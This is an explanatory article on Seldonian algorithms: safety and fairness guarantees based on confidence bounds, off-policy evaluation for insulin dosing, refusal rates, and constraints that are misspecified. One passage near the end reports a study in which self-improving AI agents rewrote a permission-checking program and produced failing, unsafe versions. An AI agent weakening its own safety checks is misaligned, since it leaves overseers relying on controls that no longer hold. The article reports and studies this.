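All of these results come from simulations or archived records. Neither Thomas and colleagues nor the FRG and FARE papers report that a university, lender or hospital has used the trained models to make decisions.

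## How does it work when the model makes decisions, such as insulin doses?

Held-out records can test any prediction because they contain the right answer. If a student's grade average was 3.2, an algorithm can compute the error of every line it considers. Decisions are harder to test. A record may show that a patient took six units of insulin before lunch and that blood sugar stayed normal, but it can't show what eight units would have done. Observing that would require giving the patient eight units, but a Seldonian algorithm has to judge the new dose before anyone takes it.

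A policy is a model that makes decisions, and reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains policies. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform.

### Estimating the effect of an untried policy

The standard method is importance sampling, which reweights past outcomes. Suppose a patient's current policy chooses randomly between a lower and a higher dose each day, picking the higher one 20 percent of the time. A proposed policy would pick it half the time. The patient has 100 days of records.

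| Dose | Days | Days with low blood sugar | Chance under current policy | Chance under new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Higher | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Each day's weight is the new policy's chance of making that day's choice divided by the current policy's chance. Days with the higher dose count 2.5 times because they would be 2.5 times as common under the new policy. The weights of the eight bad days add up to 4 × 0.625 + 4 × 2.5 = 12.5, so the new policy should cause low blood sugar on about 12.5 percent of days, compared with 8 percent now.

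This estimate is right on average, but it depends heavily on the 20 days with the higher dose. If the current policy had never given that dose, the records would contain no information about it.

The noise grows quickly with the number of decisions in each record, because a record's weight is the product of its decisions' weights. With ten such decisions, the weight can range from 0.009 to about 9,500, so a few rare records dominate the estimate and most barely affect it. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of records by dividing the actual number by the average squared weight. By that rule, 1,000 records count as 640 with one decision each, 262 with three, 12 with ten and less than one with twenty.

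This weakens the confidence bounds. For 1,000 records of ten decisions each, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 369 on a rate of harm that cannot exceed 1. The t-test bound would usually be much narrower, but it is unreliable here, as it is for rare harms, because the sample may contain none of the records that matter most. UMass Amherst lists a later Seldonian method that replaces "high-variance" importance sampling with a learned model of how the world responds to decisions. This reduces the noise, but the learned model may be wrong.

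### A limit set by the current policy

For policies, Thomas and colleagues used the constraint for marked outcomes, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm not return a policy that increases the user's measure of harm. The new policy in the example above violates this constraint because it raises the rate of low blood sugar from 8 to 12.5 percent. The user only has to score past days, and the algorithm uses importance sampling to estimate from those scores how much harm an untried policy would cause.

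The algorithm tests every candidate on the user's short list against all the records, without splitting the data as NDLR does. A candidate passes if an upper confidence bound on its harm is no higher than a lower confidence bound on the current policy's harm. The algorithm returns the passing candidate with the best estimated objective.

Because the algorithm tests many candidates on the same data, it makes each bound stricter. With 27 candidates it needs 28 bounds, and each may fail with probability δ/28, or about 0.18 percent when δ is 0.05. The probability that all the bounds hold is then at least 95 percent, whichever candidate the algorithm picks. In large samples, this makes the margins about 50 percent wider than they would be for a single candidate. Discarding 55 percent of the data would widen them by the same amount, so the method makes sense only for short lists of candidates.

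### The diabetes simulation

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin and often inject some before meals. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the long term. Too large a dose can make it dangerously low, causing confusion, coma or even death. Thomas and colleagues used a simple formula for the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − 108) / CF + carbohydrate / CR.

Blood sugar is measured in milligrams per deciliter, and the target is 108. CF is the expected drop in blood sugar from one unit of insulin, and CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. With a CF of 12.5 and a CR of 10, someone with a blood sugar of 158 who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate would inject 4 units to lower their blood sugar and 6 to cover the meal, for a total of 10. The right values of CF and CR differ from person to person, and the algorithm searched for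 better ones.

The patient was "adult#003" in T1DMS, a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of diabetes treatments. The simulated patient ate three meals a day, with random times and sizes. The researchers assumed that a physician had proposed a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15. This range included near-optimal settings, with CR around 10, and dangerous ones, with CR around 8.5. Each day's settings were chosen at random from the range, because a patient who used the same settings every day would provide no evidence about any others.

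Each of the 27 candidates covered a quarter of the physician's range. The settings were chosen once a day, so each day was a single decision and there were no weights to multiply. Because every draw was uniform, the algorithm could reweight the data by averaging the days whose settings fell inside the candidate's range and ignoring the rest. The experiment therefore avoided the hardest part of off-policy evaluation, which is judging long chains of decisions.

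A rough model of the patient helped reduce the noise further. The algorithm averaged the differences between actual and predicted outcomes, then added the model's average prediction for the candidate. Errors in the model cancel out on average, so the model did not have to be accurate. In fact, choosing settings with the model alone led to frequent episodes of low blood sugar.

The objective penalized the squared distance from the target of 108, counting distances below it twice as much as those above it. The measure of harm applied the same penalty, but only to low readings. Thomas and colleagues compared their algorithm with an unconstrained version that used the same candidates and estimates but returned the candidate with the best estimated objective. They set δ to 0.05 and ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from five days to a year.

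### What the simulation found

The constrained algorithm began to propose changes after about one month of data, and by five months it proposed one in every trial. The supplement gives the latter figure as roughly 180 days, which is closer to six months. In 2017, Thomas and colleagues reported that an earlier version of the experiment needed three to six months. None of the changes in the 2019 experiment increased the measure of harm. With no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate for a given amount of data is probably below 1.5 percent.

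The unconstrained version always proposed a change. When it had little data, the change often made low blood sugar worse, even though the objective penalized low blood sugar. With few days of records, noise sometimes made a candidate look best when it was worse than the current policy, so a heavier penalty would not have solved the problem.

The unconstrained version became fairly safe with more data. After about 75 days, at least 95 percent of its changes did not increase harm. The constrained algorithm began to propose changes frequently at about the same point, which Thomas and colleagues take to mean that the guarantee added little delay. The timing also suggests that someone who knew to wait 75 days could have done without the safety test for this patient. But nobody would know that number in advance, and the test could identify a suitable time from the data alone.

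Thomas and colleagues say the physician's range doesn't explain the algorithm's safety, because the unconstrained version had the same range and still did harm. But the range did make it easier for a candidate policy to improve on the current one. The current policy sometimes drew settings from the dangerous end of the range, so a candidate could reduce harm just by avoiding that end.

The algorithm reduced low blood sugar partly by making high blood sugar more common, which no constraint prohibited. When Thomas and colleagues instead forbade any increase in the time spent above 180, the algorithm returned no policy in any trial. They checked all 27 candidates and found that each would either break this constraint or worsen the objective. With a different starting range, which caused both low and high blood sugar more often, the algorithm reduced both.

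The algorithm needed more data when the score counted only the minutes spent below 70 than when it used the graded penalty, probably because many days had few or no such minutes.

The researchers repeated the tests on all ten adults in the simulator. The constrained algorithm's failure rate stayed well below 5 percent for every patient and every constraint, while the unconstrained version often did harm. But each test had only 32 trials, and even zero failures in 32 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 9 percent.

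The guarantee applies to one person, which is an unusual strength of this design. Clinical studies typically show that a treatment is better on average across many patients, but it may not be better for a particular patient. Here, all the data came from one patient, and the comparison between the old and new policies was for that patient.

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation. It was quasi-Seldonian because it used t-test bounds. They chose these because exact bounds often require far more data. The t-test bounds also treat days as independent, but repeated episodes of low blood sugar can make a real person less able to notice the next one. The dosing formula ignored insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulation left out physical activity. The researchers recommend more realistic simulations before any clinical use.

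### Fair decisions about one person at a time

Many problems require only one decision per case. A bank decides once on each loan application, and a website shows each visitor one lesson. A contextual bandit is an algorithm for such problems that takes in some facts about a person, chooses an action and observes only that action's result. An offline contextual bandit learns from existing records. Each record involves one decision, so importance sampling works much better than it does for long sequences of decisions.

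*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) introduced RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for this setting. It uses 40 percent of its training data to choose a candidate and 60 percent for the safety test. The user can write a fairness constraint as a formula, which RobinHood bounds one part at a time.

Metevier and colleagues based one of their three tests on a real teaching experiment. They invented an arithmetic operation, $, and wrote three tutorials to explain it. A $ B is calculated by dividing A by 10, rounding up and multiplying by B, so 16 $ 4 is 8. The first tutorial was clear, the second was deliberately convoluted, and the third gave men a straightforward definition and women a wrong one. Everyone then answered ten questions. The records covered 1,403 women and 1,178 men, and the researchers reweighted them to represent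 a population that was 80 percent male. An algorithm that maximizes the average score for this population may well choose the third tutorial, because most users are men and it works for them.

The other tests used the German credit data and records of criminal reoffending released by the news organization ProPublica. Metevier and colleagues report that RobinHood found fair policies in all three settings and performed competitively with other bandit algorithms. On the credit data, with a limit of 23 percentage points on the difference in approval rates between men and women, the ordinary algorithms soon returned fair policies too, because the best-performing policies were also fair. In a separate comparison over 50 trials, with disparate impact as the constraint, RobinHood kept its failure rate within the permitted 5 percent. Some of the experiments, including the tutoring test, used approximate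 bounds, so the versions of RobinHood in those experiments were quasi-Seldonian.

RobinHood can also handle a kind of fairness that compares each group's outcome with the best outcome possible for that group. Suppose a personal finance course aims to raise incomes in Maryland and Mississippi. In 2015, the average income was $75,847 in Maryland and $40,593 in Mississippi, and no course could close that gap. It is more reasonable to require that people in each state end up within $500 of the best income that any available course could achieve for them.

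The algorithm has to bound the best result without knowing which policy produces it, so it computes an upper confidence bound for every policy and takes the highest. Having many policies doesn't multiply the chance of error, because the highest bound is at least as high as the best policy's bound, which fails with probability at most δ.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood is hard to scale to large data sets with many variables, and that it may sacrifice too much performance. It attributes these problems to both the high-probability guarantee and the search method, which tries policies without using information about which changes would improve them. The search method is easier to fix, because a designer can replace it without affecting the safety test. The guarantee requires enough data to compute a confidence bound.

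Off-policy evaluation already works at a large scale for single decisions. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used it to assess 43,000 hints and other forms of help in an online tutoring system. They had records from a million students, far more data than one patient could provide.

### Guaranteeing only that performance won't drop

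Safe policy improvement methods, including the 2015 algorithm that preceded the Seldonian framework, guarantee with high probability that a new policy will do at least as well as the old one on the main objective. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) describes a version for single decisions. It directly optimizes a bound on the new policy's performance, so the same records can be used to choose the policy and support the guarantee, with no need for held-out data.

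Thomas and colleagues regard these methods as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian algorithms that permit only one definition of harm, a drop in the objective. That is enough for an advertiser who cares only about clicks, but not when the objective combines several goals. In the diabetes problem, a policy could improve the objective by greatly reducing high blood sugar while causing somewhat more low blood sugar. A guarantee on the objective would allow that policy, but a separate constraint on low blood sugar would rule it out.

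The diabetes algorithm doesn't check that a policy improves the objective before returning it. In the main experiment its changes always improved the objective, but a user who wants a guarantee has to add improvement as a second constraint.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

A much larger body of research, constrained reinforcement learning, trains policies to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average of another quantity, such as collisions per trip, below a limit. A Seldonian g is usually an average too, so the two approaches can express many of the same limits. A typical constrained method estimates the average during training and steers the policy towards the limit. Unlike a Seldonian algorithm, it doesn't test the finished policy with a confidence bound or withhold it if it fails.

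Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many such algorithms are safe only once training has converged. Before then they may break the limit, which matters little in a simulator but a great deal on a real robot. Their method aims to be safe from the first attempt. It draws several plausible models of the robot's behavior and accepts a policy only if its average cost stays within the limit in all of them. As the robot gathers data, the models become more alike and the method can accept more ambitious policies.

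The proof requires the user to start with a model whose error has a known limit, and at least one policy must be safe for every possibility within that limit. The method must also draw enough models for one of them to be close to the truth, which can require a very large number. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in simulations and on real robots. The theorem does not cover runs with fewer models than it requires, so those runs rely on this experimental evidence.

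*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) describes an algorithm much closer to the Seldonian design. It trains a neural network to control a simulated body, then tests it on new random scenarios. If the policy fails in any of them, the algorithm adds those scenarios to the training set and retrains. It returns a policy only after a test without failures, or "no solution found" if it runs out of computing time. The aim is 99 percent confidence that the policy fails in at most 1 percent of scenarios. For a single policy, 459 scenarios without a failure would be enough, because a policy that fails 1 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of passing them all. Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000, which leaves room for testing several candidates in turn.

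They ran the same safety check on 25 publicly available policies trained by standard methods, and 19 failed. These policies had been trained with a bonus for avoiding unsafe states such as falling over, but as in the diabetes simulation, rewarding safe behavior did not ensure it. The new algorithm produced a policy that passed even for a simulated humanoid, one of the hardest standard tests. Curcio and colleagues write that this policy guarantees the humanoid never falls, but their certificate supports only the claim that it fails in at most 1 percent of scenarios. The certificate also applies only to the simulator, where scenarios are easy to run and falls injure nobody.

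*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses simulation to prepare for a real task rather than to certify the final policy. The method trains on many simulated versions of the task to find one policy that is safe in all of them and a set of others that perform better in particular versions. On the real task, it starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in the better ones as it collects evidence. If some policy is safe by a clear margin in every version, then with high probability every policy the method uses on the real task stays within the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour have tested the method only in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares, where it learned faster than the methods they compared it with and stayed safe throughout.

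## How often does the algorithm refuse, and can refusals be reduced?

A Seldonian algorithm refuses when the upper confidence bound on its candidate's g is above zero. The bound is the candidate's measured g plus a margin for sampling error, and either can be too large. The margin is too large if there are few held-out records or the method used to compute the bound is loose. The measured g is too large if candidate selection found a poor model or if no model can meet the constraint.

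The algorithm returns No Solution Found in every case, but the remedy depends on the cause. More data narrows the margin but can't make an impossible constraint satisfiable. Thomas and colleagues list explaining the cause to the user as an open problem. The candidate data already give a strong hint, and examining them doesn't weaken the guarantee, which rests only on the held-out data. If g is well above zero even for the most compliant model found on the candidate data, collecting more records probably won't help.

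### How many test cases the guarantee needs

Suppose again that a user forbids any model that harms more than 2 percent of people, with δ at 0.05. The number of test cases a model needs in order to pass depends on how often it causes harm in those cases.

| Observed rate of harm | Hoeffding's bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,745 cases | 149 cases |
| 1% | about 15,000 cases | 600 cases (6 harms) |
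| 1.9% | about 1.5 million cases | over 50,000 cases |

With Hoeffding's bound, the observed rate plus a margin must not exceed the limit. If the limit is 2 percent and the observed rate is 1 percent, the margin can be at most one percentage point, which requires about 15,000 cases. The exact binomial bound uses the probability of seeing so few harms if the model really harmed 2 percent of people. Such a model would average 12 harms in 600 cases and would cause 6 or fewer only 4.4 percent of the time. That is below the 5 percent threshold, so 6 harms in 600 cases is few enough to pass. With no harms at all, 149 cases are enough, because a model that harmed 2 percent of people would produce that result just under 5 percent of the time.

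Changing the bound therefore saves a factor of 25 in the middle row. But no bound helps much when the model is close to the limit, as in the last row.

These are observed rates, which can differ from a model's true rate. A model with a true rate of 1 percent passes the 149-case test only 22 percent of the time and the 600-case test 61 percent of the time. The test needs about 1,300 cases for that model to pass 90 percent of the time.

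Limits on very rare harms are much harder to certify. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, a model needs about 300,000 test cases without a single harm, or 15 billion with Hoeffding's bound. No bound can reduce the 300,000, because a model right at the limit would pass any shorter test more than 5 percent of the time. Even a model that harms 1 person in 200,000, half the limit, would fail the 300,000-case test more often than not.

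The safety test for a fairness constraint also has fewer relevant records than the size of the data set suggests. If one group makes up 5 percent of the applicants in 10,000 loan records, and 60 percent of the records go to the safety test, the test has about 300 records from that group. Equal opportunity counts only people who would repay. If 60 percent of the group would, that leaves 180 people, and the margin of error on their rejection rate alone can be 7 percentage points in either direction.

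Adding constraints makes refusal more likely, since the candidate has to pass every test. A candidate with a 95 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 36 percent chance of passing them all.

### Constraints that no model can meet

In the résumé problem, no model can give the two groups both nearly equal average predictions and nearly equal average errors, because for every model

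(gap in average predictions) − (gap in average errors) = gap in average aptitudes = 2.

If the user limits both gaps to 0.1, the left side can't exceed 0.2. The two limits would have to add up to at least 2 for any model to comply. More data only makes a refusal more certain. Thomas and colleagues consider the refusal useful, because users of a method built around one fixed definition of fairness can't discover the conflict.

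They also cite proofs that many common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants would repay a loan. A lender's model wrongly rejects 20 percent of those who would repay and wrongly approves 20 percent of those who would not, in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. It approves 56 men, of whom 48 repay, and 44 women, of whom 32 repay, so its approvals are correct 86 percent of the time for men and 73 percent for women. A user who requires equalized odds cannot also require approvals and rejections to be equally reliable for both groups, unless the groups repay at the same rate or the model makes no mistakes.

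Such proofs concern exact equality, while a Seldonian constraint allows differences up to a threshold ε. This model would meet both demands if the user tolerated a 14-point difference in reliability. So whether a combination of demands is impossible depends on how strict the limits are, and a user who doesn't know the population can't always tell beforehand if a combination is possible.

Thomas and colleagues may not fully explain some of the refusals in their diabetes simulation. Under the constraint on high blood sugar, the algorithm always refused, which they called ideal behavior because any candidate that met the constraint would have worsened the objective. They explain frequent refusals in eight of the ten simulated adults in a similar way. But the algorithm doesn't test the objective, so it could have returned such a candidate. If any existed, the refusals must also reflect differences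 too small to detect in a year of data.

### Solution rates in published experiments

Thomas and colleagues measured how often their algorithms returned a solution in the résumé, student-grade and insulin experiments. Hoag and colleagues measured this for synthetic house prices, and Luo and colleagues measured it for their fair representations of census records.

| Experiment | Amount of data | How often the algorithm returned a model |
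|---|---|---|
| Résumés, Hoeffding's bound | about 300,000 applicants | more than half the time |
| Résumés, t-test bound | about 10,000 applicants | more than half the time |
| House prices | about 1,000 data points | began to return models |
| Grade averages | 43,302 students | in every run |
| Insulin doses | about 1 month | began to propose changes |
| Insulin doses | 5 to 6 months | in every trial |
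| Census records (*Adult*) | about 25,000 people | at least 90 percent of the time |

In the house-price example, a model predicts a house's price from its size and must be similarly accurate in two zip codes. With fewer than about 1,000 data points, the toolkit returned no model. Ordinary linear regression returned a model at every sample size, but always violated the constraint. The toolkit's Seldonian model satisfied the constraint but was less accurate.

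How much data the algorithm needs depends on the margin between a constraint's limit and what a good model achieves, relative to the noise in the measurements. Halving that margin roughly quadruples the data required, so a data set of a few thousand records can be ample for one constraint and far too small for another.

The way the algorithm searches for a candidate also affects how often it refuses, though less. When Seldonian ML repeated the student-grade classification experiments with a different search method, the algorithm reached a solution rate of 100 percent with slightly less data than in 2019. Luo and colleagues found that a more predictive candidate isn't always more likely to pass the test. Training their representations for a specific task made them slightly more useful but could also reveal more about people's sex, and some of those candidates then failed.

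The 90 percent figure from Luo and colleagues is probably higher than a new user would get on a first attempt. They tuned their method's settings on validation data, training at least three times with each combination, and prioritized the settings that produced the fewest refusals. This is legitimate, but it takes extra data and many training runs.

### Why solution rates matter

An algorithm that always refuses is useless but "trivially Seldonian", as Thomas and colleagues put it, because every refusal counts as compliance.

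An algorithm that ignores the data, returns an arbitrary model 5 percent of the time and otherwise refuses is also useless. Yet with δ at 0.05 it satisfies the definition, even if every model it returns is terrible. A failure rate below δ is therefore evidence of good behavior only if the algorithm returns models much more often than δ. Any report of a low failure rate should also give the solution rate.

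### The danger of trying again

People naturally respond to a refusal by changing something, such as the learning rate, and running the algorithm again. Each new attempt gives a violating model another chance to pass by luck.

Suppose every candidate slightly violates the constraint and passes the test 5 percent of the time (δ = 0.05). With ten attempts, each on new test data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the tests are not independent, it can reach 10δ, or 50 percent. The output doesn't show how many attempts the user made. Luo and colleagues give this problem as the reason their method never tests a second candidate after the first one fails.

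Reusing the same held-out records can be worse. A user who sees the exact value of the bound can adjust the model until it fits those particular records, and then even the 50 percent limit no longer applies.

### Ways to test several candidates

The algorithm can test more than one candidate if it accounts for this in advance. The simplest way is to divide δ among the candidates, as the insulin algorithm does. With ten candidates, each test uses a tolerance of 0.005, and the number of harm-free cases needed for the 2 percent limit rises from 149 to 263. With 1,000 candidates, it rises to 491. The number grows slowly in this example because each extra harm-free case reduces the probability of passing by luck by a constant factor.

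Dividing δ even allows the algorithm to choose each new candidate after the previous one fails, as long as it stops at the first success and learns nothing from the held-out data except that the earlier candidates failed. Only one sequence of failures is then possible, so the candidates are in effect fixed before testing starts.

A user who doesn't know how many runs there will be can assign half of δ to the first run, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, so the total never exceeds δ. The first run then needs 183 harm-free cases and the second needs 217. Thomas and colleagues suggest confidence sequences for the same purpose. These bounds hold at every sample size simultaneously, so an algorithm can check them after each new record and still stay within δ.

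Fixed-order testing avoids dividing δ. Suppose a hospital's model recommends a treatment when a patient's score is above some cut-off, and there are ten possible cut-offs. Before looking at the held-out data, the algorithm puts them in order, usually from most to least cautious. It tests each at the full δ of 0.05, stops at the first failure and returns the last cut-off that passed. It can return a violating cut-off only if the first violating one in the list passes its test. Because that is a single cut-off, fixed in advance, it passes with probability at most 5 percent. The weakness is that a chance failure early in the list prevents the algorithm from testing any later cut-offs.

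Learn Then Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns these ideas into a general method. It starts with an already trained model and a list of possible settings for it.

1. For each setting, the algorithm assumes that the harm exceeds the limit and computes a p-value, a bound on the probability of seeing results at least this good under that assumption. For 6 harms in 600 cases and a limit of 2 percent, the p-value is 0.044.
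2. It applies a correction for multiple tests, such as dividing δ or fixed-order testing, and keeps the settings that pass.
3. The user picks any of the remaining settings, for instance the most accurate one.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining setting complies, so the user may choose among them using the same data. If none remains, the procedure refuses. The whole procedure meets the Seldonian definition, and it suits large models because it needs no retraining. It can succeed only if at least one of the listed settings is safe enough.

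### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2022, needs less data because it makes a different promise. It applies to a setting that can only reduce harm as it becomes more cautious, such as the cut-off in the hospital example. For yes-or-no harms, the algorithm picks the most ambitious setting at which

(harms observed + 1) / (cases + 1) ≤ limit.

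The extra 1 counts the next patient as harmed, as a precaution. With a limit of 2 percent, 49 cases without harm are enough, compared with 149 for the exact binomial bound. In 600 cases the formula allows 11 harms, while the exact bound allows 6.

In return, the user gets only a limit on expected loss, as with Prinster and colleagues' method. If many hospitals each collected their own data and used this method, the rate of harm averaged over all of them would be at most 2 percent. But with 600 cases each and a finely adjustable cut-off, about 46 percent of hospitals would have a rate above 2 percent, most of them by less than a percentage point. A Seldonian guarantee with δ at 0.05 would allow at most 5 percent of hospitals to be above 2 percent.

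Conformal risk control also never refuses, but only because it assumes that the most cautious setting is already known to be safe. The user has to supply a fallback before the algorithm starts.

### Getting more from the same data

The best way to divide the data depends partly on the model. NDLR can use a much smaller share for candidate selection than Luo and colleagues do, because a straight line has far fewer numbers to learn than their neural networks.

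A user can often calculate the size of the test in advance. If a model is expected to harm 1 percent of people and the limit is 2 percent, it needs about 1,300 test cases to pass nine times in ten. With 2,000 records, that leaves only 700 for training. With 100,000, the test uses a little over 1 percent of the data, although a larger test would allow a more ambitious candidate. Thomas and colleagues suggest a more flexible way to split the data, in which the algorithm moves records one at a time from the test part to the candidate part and determines when to stop, but they leave its design to future work.

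Splitting works badly when the effects are small and the noise is large, because the two parts of the data may favor different models. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for companies that run digital experiments. In its example, a company wants to text the users it is most likely to retain, without greatly increasing its messaging costs. A policy that looks safe in the first part of the data often fails in the second. Correcting for the number of policies tested avoids the split, but makes each test very strict when the list of policies is long.

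Their method uses all the data both to choose policies and to test them. It deliberately adds noise to the choice so that no single record has much influence, an idea from privacy research. Because the choice then reveals little about the records behind it, the algorithm can test the chosen policies on those same records with a moderate correction. On real data from a large technology company, the algorithm found policies it could certify up to 300 percent more often than with other approaches.

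That is the best result Cho and colleagues report, and it applies to long lists of policies and noisy data. The method requires a finite list of policies, one decision per person, and data from an experiment in which every option had a known minimum chance of being assigned. One version is valid at any sample size, but a more powerful version is only approximately valid, like a quasi-Seldonian algorithm. Thomas and colleagues had mentioned a related technique, the reusable holdout, as a possible way to test several candidates.

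It is still unclear whether refusals always disappear with enough data. Thomas and colleagues raise this question about their general-purpose algorithm, which doubles the margin during candidate selection, but they have no proof that it will eventually find a model whenever one exists that meets the constraint with room to spare.

### What to do after a refusal

The usual response to a refusal is to keep the current system and collect more data. The old held-out records can join the candidate data for the next run, but the next test needs new records. The result of the failed test helps estimate how many. If the candidate harmed 1.5 percent of people and the limit is 2 percent, a similar result would pass with about 2,200 records.

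A user who can't wait may relax the constraint. Suppose the candidate harmed 8 of 600 people. The exact upper bound on the rate of harm is 2.4 percent, so the candidate fails a limit of 2 percent. The user could accept it with a limit of 2.4 percent, and the statistics would still be sound. The true rate exceeds the new limit only if the bound has failed, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. But relaxing the limit means tolerating more harm, so whoever set the original limit should make that decision and record it.

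The same candidate would pass the original limit if δ were about 0.15, but a user who raises δ after seeing the result until the candidate passes has no fixed limit on the probability of error. Training a new candidate for the relaxed ε counts as a new attempt, which needs either new test data or a share of δ set aside in advance.

Thomas and colleagues reject the simplest option, dropping the constraint and using an ordinary algorithm when the data are too scarce for a guarantee. Scarce data make an ordinary algorithm more dangerous, as the insulin experiment showed.

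### When there is no safe fallback

The definition treats every refusal as safe, but a refusal is only as safe as whatever stays in use. Suppose a hospital's current model harms 3 percent of patients, the limit is 2 percent, and the algorithm refuses 40 percent of the time. Then 40 percent of hospitals in this position keep using a model that violates the limit, even though the guarantee holds. The insulin constraint avoids this problem because it only forbids doing worse than the current policy.

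In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed the problem in AI agents that improve their own software. Language models repeatedly rewrote a program that had to check permissions before acting, and a set of tests determined which versions could run. In one experiment, two language models each tried to repair 42 programs that had already failed. Both proposed repairs also failed in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all of these cases, keeping the current program after the rejection left an unsafe program running, while going back to the original, correct program restored safety.

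These tests were ordinary software tests without confidence bounds, but the lesson also applies to Seldonian algorithms. Zhang and colleagues also found that a version that had passed earlier tests could fail after the permission rules changed. They therefore recommend using a fallback only if it passes the current tests, and pausing the system if nothing does.

Pausing isn't always possible. A health service in a new epidemic has to distribute its first vaccines and has no earlier policy to return to. Thomas and colleagues accept that their framework may not work in such cases. They mention a weaker standard that can produce a model with any amount of data. It requires that a third party could not use the same data to show, with high confidence, that the model violates the constraint. This reverses the burden of proof. Suppose the model may harm at most 2 percent of people and is tested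 on 50. A model that harmed 3 of them would meet the standard, because a model exactly at the limit would harm 3 or more about 8 percent of the time. Yet its observed rate of harm would be 6 percent, three times the limit. Thomas and colleagues do not consider guarantees of this kind satisfying.

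## What happens when the stated constraint is the wrong one?

Prinster and colleagues illustrate the Seldonian framework with the constraint "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%". Before an algorithm can test this, somebody has to decide what counts as harm, to whom, and how it shows up in the records. Those decisions produce the constraint function g. The safety test limits only the probability of returning a model whose g is above zero, so a model can satisfy the constraint and still do serious damage if g leaves out something the user cares about.

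The statistical safeguards don't help with this kind of mistake. Held-out data protect against a model that looks acceptable only by luck on the data used to choose it. But the algorithm applies the same formula to both parts of the data, so the held-out check has the same flaw. More data can even increase the risk, because the algorithm declines to return a model less often and so becomes more likely to return the harmful one.

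### Harms that nobody listed

Thomas and colleagues don't claim to cover harms that the user never thought of, but the formula can also omit known harms. In their diabetes simulation, the constraint covered only low blood sugar, and the algorithm reduced it partly by making high blood sugar more common. They also mention that high insulin levels do some long-term damage, so a treatment should inject less insulin where possible, but neither the objective nor the constraint in their main experiment counted the amount injected. They reasonably consider this damage minor next to the danger of low blood sugar, but a patient who saw only the guarantee would not know that someone had made that judgment.

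### Averages that hide a subgroup

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that approves every Black man, every white woman and nobody else, in a population where the four combinations of race and sex are equally common.

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
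| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a user limits the gap between the sexes and the gap between the races to 15 points each, a classifier can reject every Black woman and still get g = −0.15, the best possible value, on both constraints.

Milder versions of this occur in real data without anyone intending them. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on four data sets of 396 to 2,053 records. They used the method behind Fairlearn and required similar false positive rates for the groups defined by each protected characteristic on its own. They then searched for combinations of characteristics with very different rates and often found substantial violations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes such violations as pervasive among common fairness algorithms.

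The remedy is to include the subgroups in the constraint. Kearns and colleagues tested an algorithm that alternates between finding the subgroup that the current classifiers treat most unequally and training a new classifier with a penalty for that inequality. This made the classifiers much fairer to subgroups but slightly less accurate. However, the researchers measured everything on the training data, so the results don't show how fair the classifiers would be to new people.

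No constraint can protect every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that can be defined by protected characteristics. The number of these groups grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, and Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning methods often find it in practice. A safety test that relied on such a search would have the same weakness as FRG's adversary, because the bound could be too low if the search missed the worst-treated group.

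Small subgroups can be poorly protected even when the search succeeds. Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population before applying the limit. With a limit of 0.01, a subgroup that makes up 2 percent of the population can have an approval rate 50 percentage points away from the average. Removing this weighting would protect small subgroups better, but the algorithm would often refuse because it has so few records from each one.

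### Measurements that miss the real harm

A constraint can also measure the wrong thing even when it covers the right people. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points to systems that use past healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness when deciding which patients need extra care. These systems underestimate the needs of people with poor access to care, because less is spent on them than on equally ill people with good access.

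Suppose typical patients in two groups are equally ill, but care costs $10,000 a year per person in one group and $6,000 in the other. A model that predicts these costs accurately has no gap between the groups in average prediction error, so it passes the kind of test that Thomas and colleagues used for student grades. If a hospital then offers extra care to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will mostly leave out the lower-cost group.

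Even a direct physical measurement can be biased. During the COVID-19 pandemic, pulse oximeters overestimated the blood oxygen of darker-skinned patients, which delayed their treatment. A constraint on how often measured oxygen falls below a safe level would inherit this error. Adding records from the same devices would narrow the confidence bound without correcting the error.

### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

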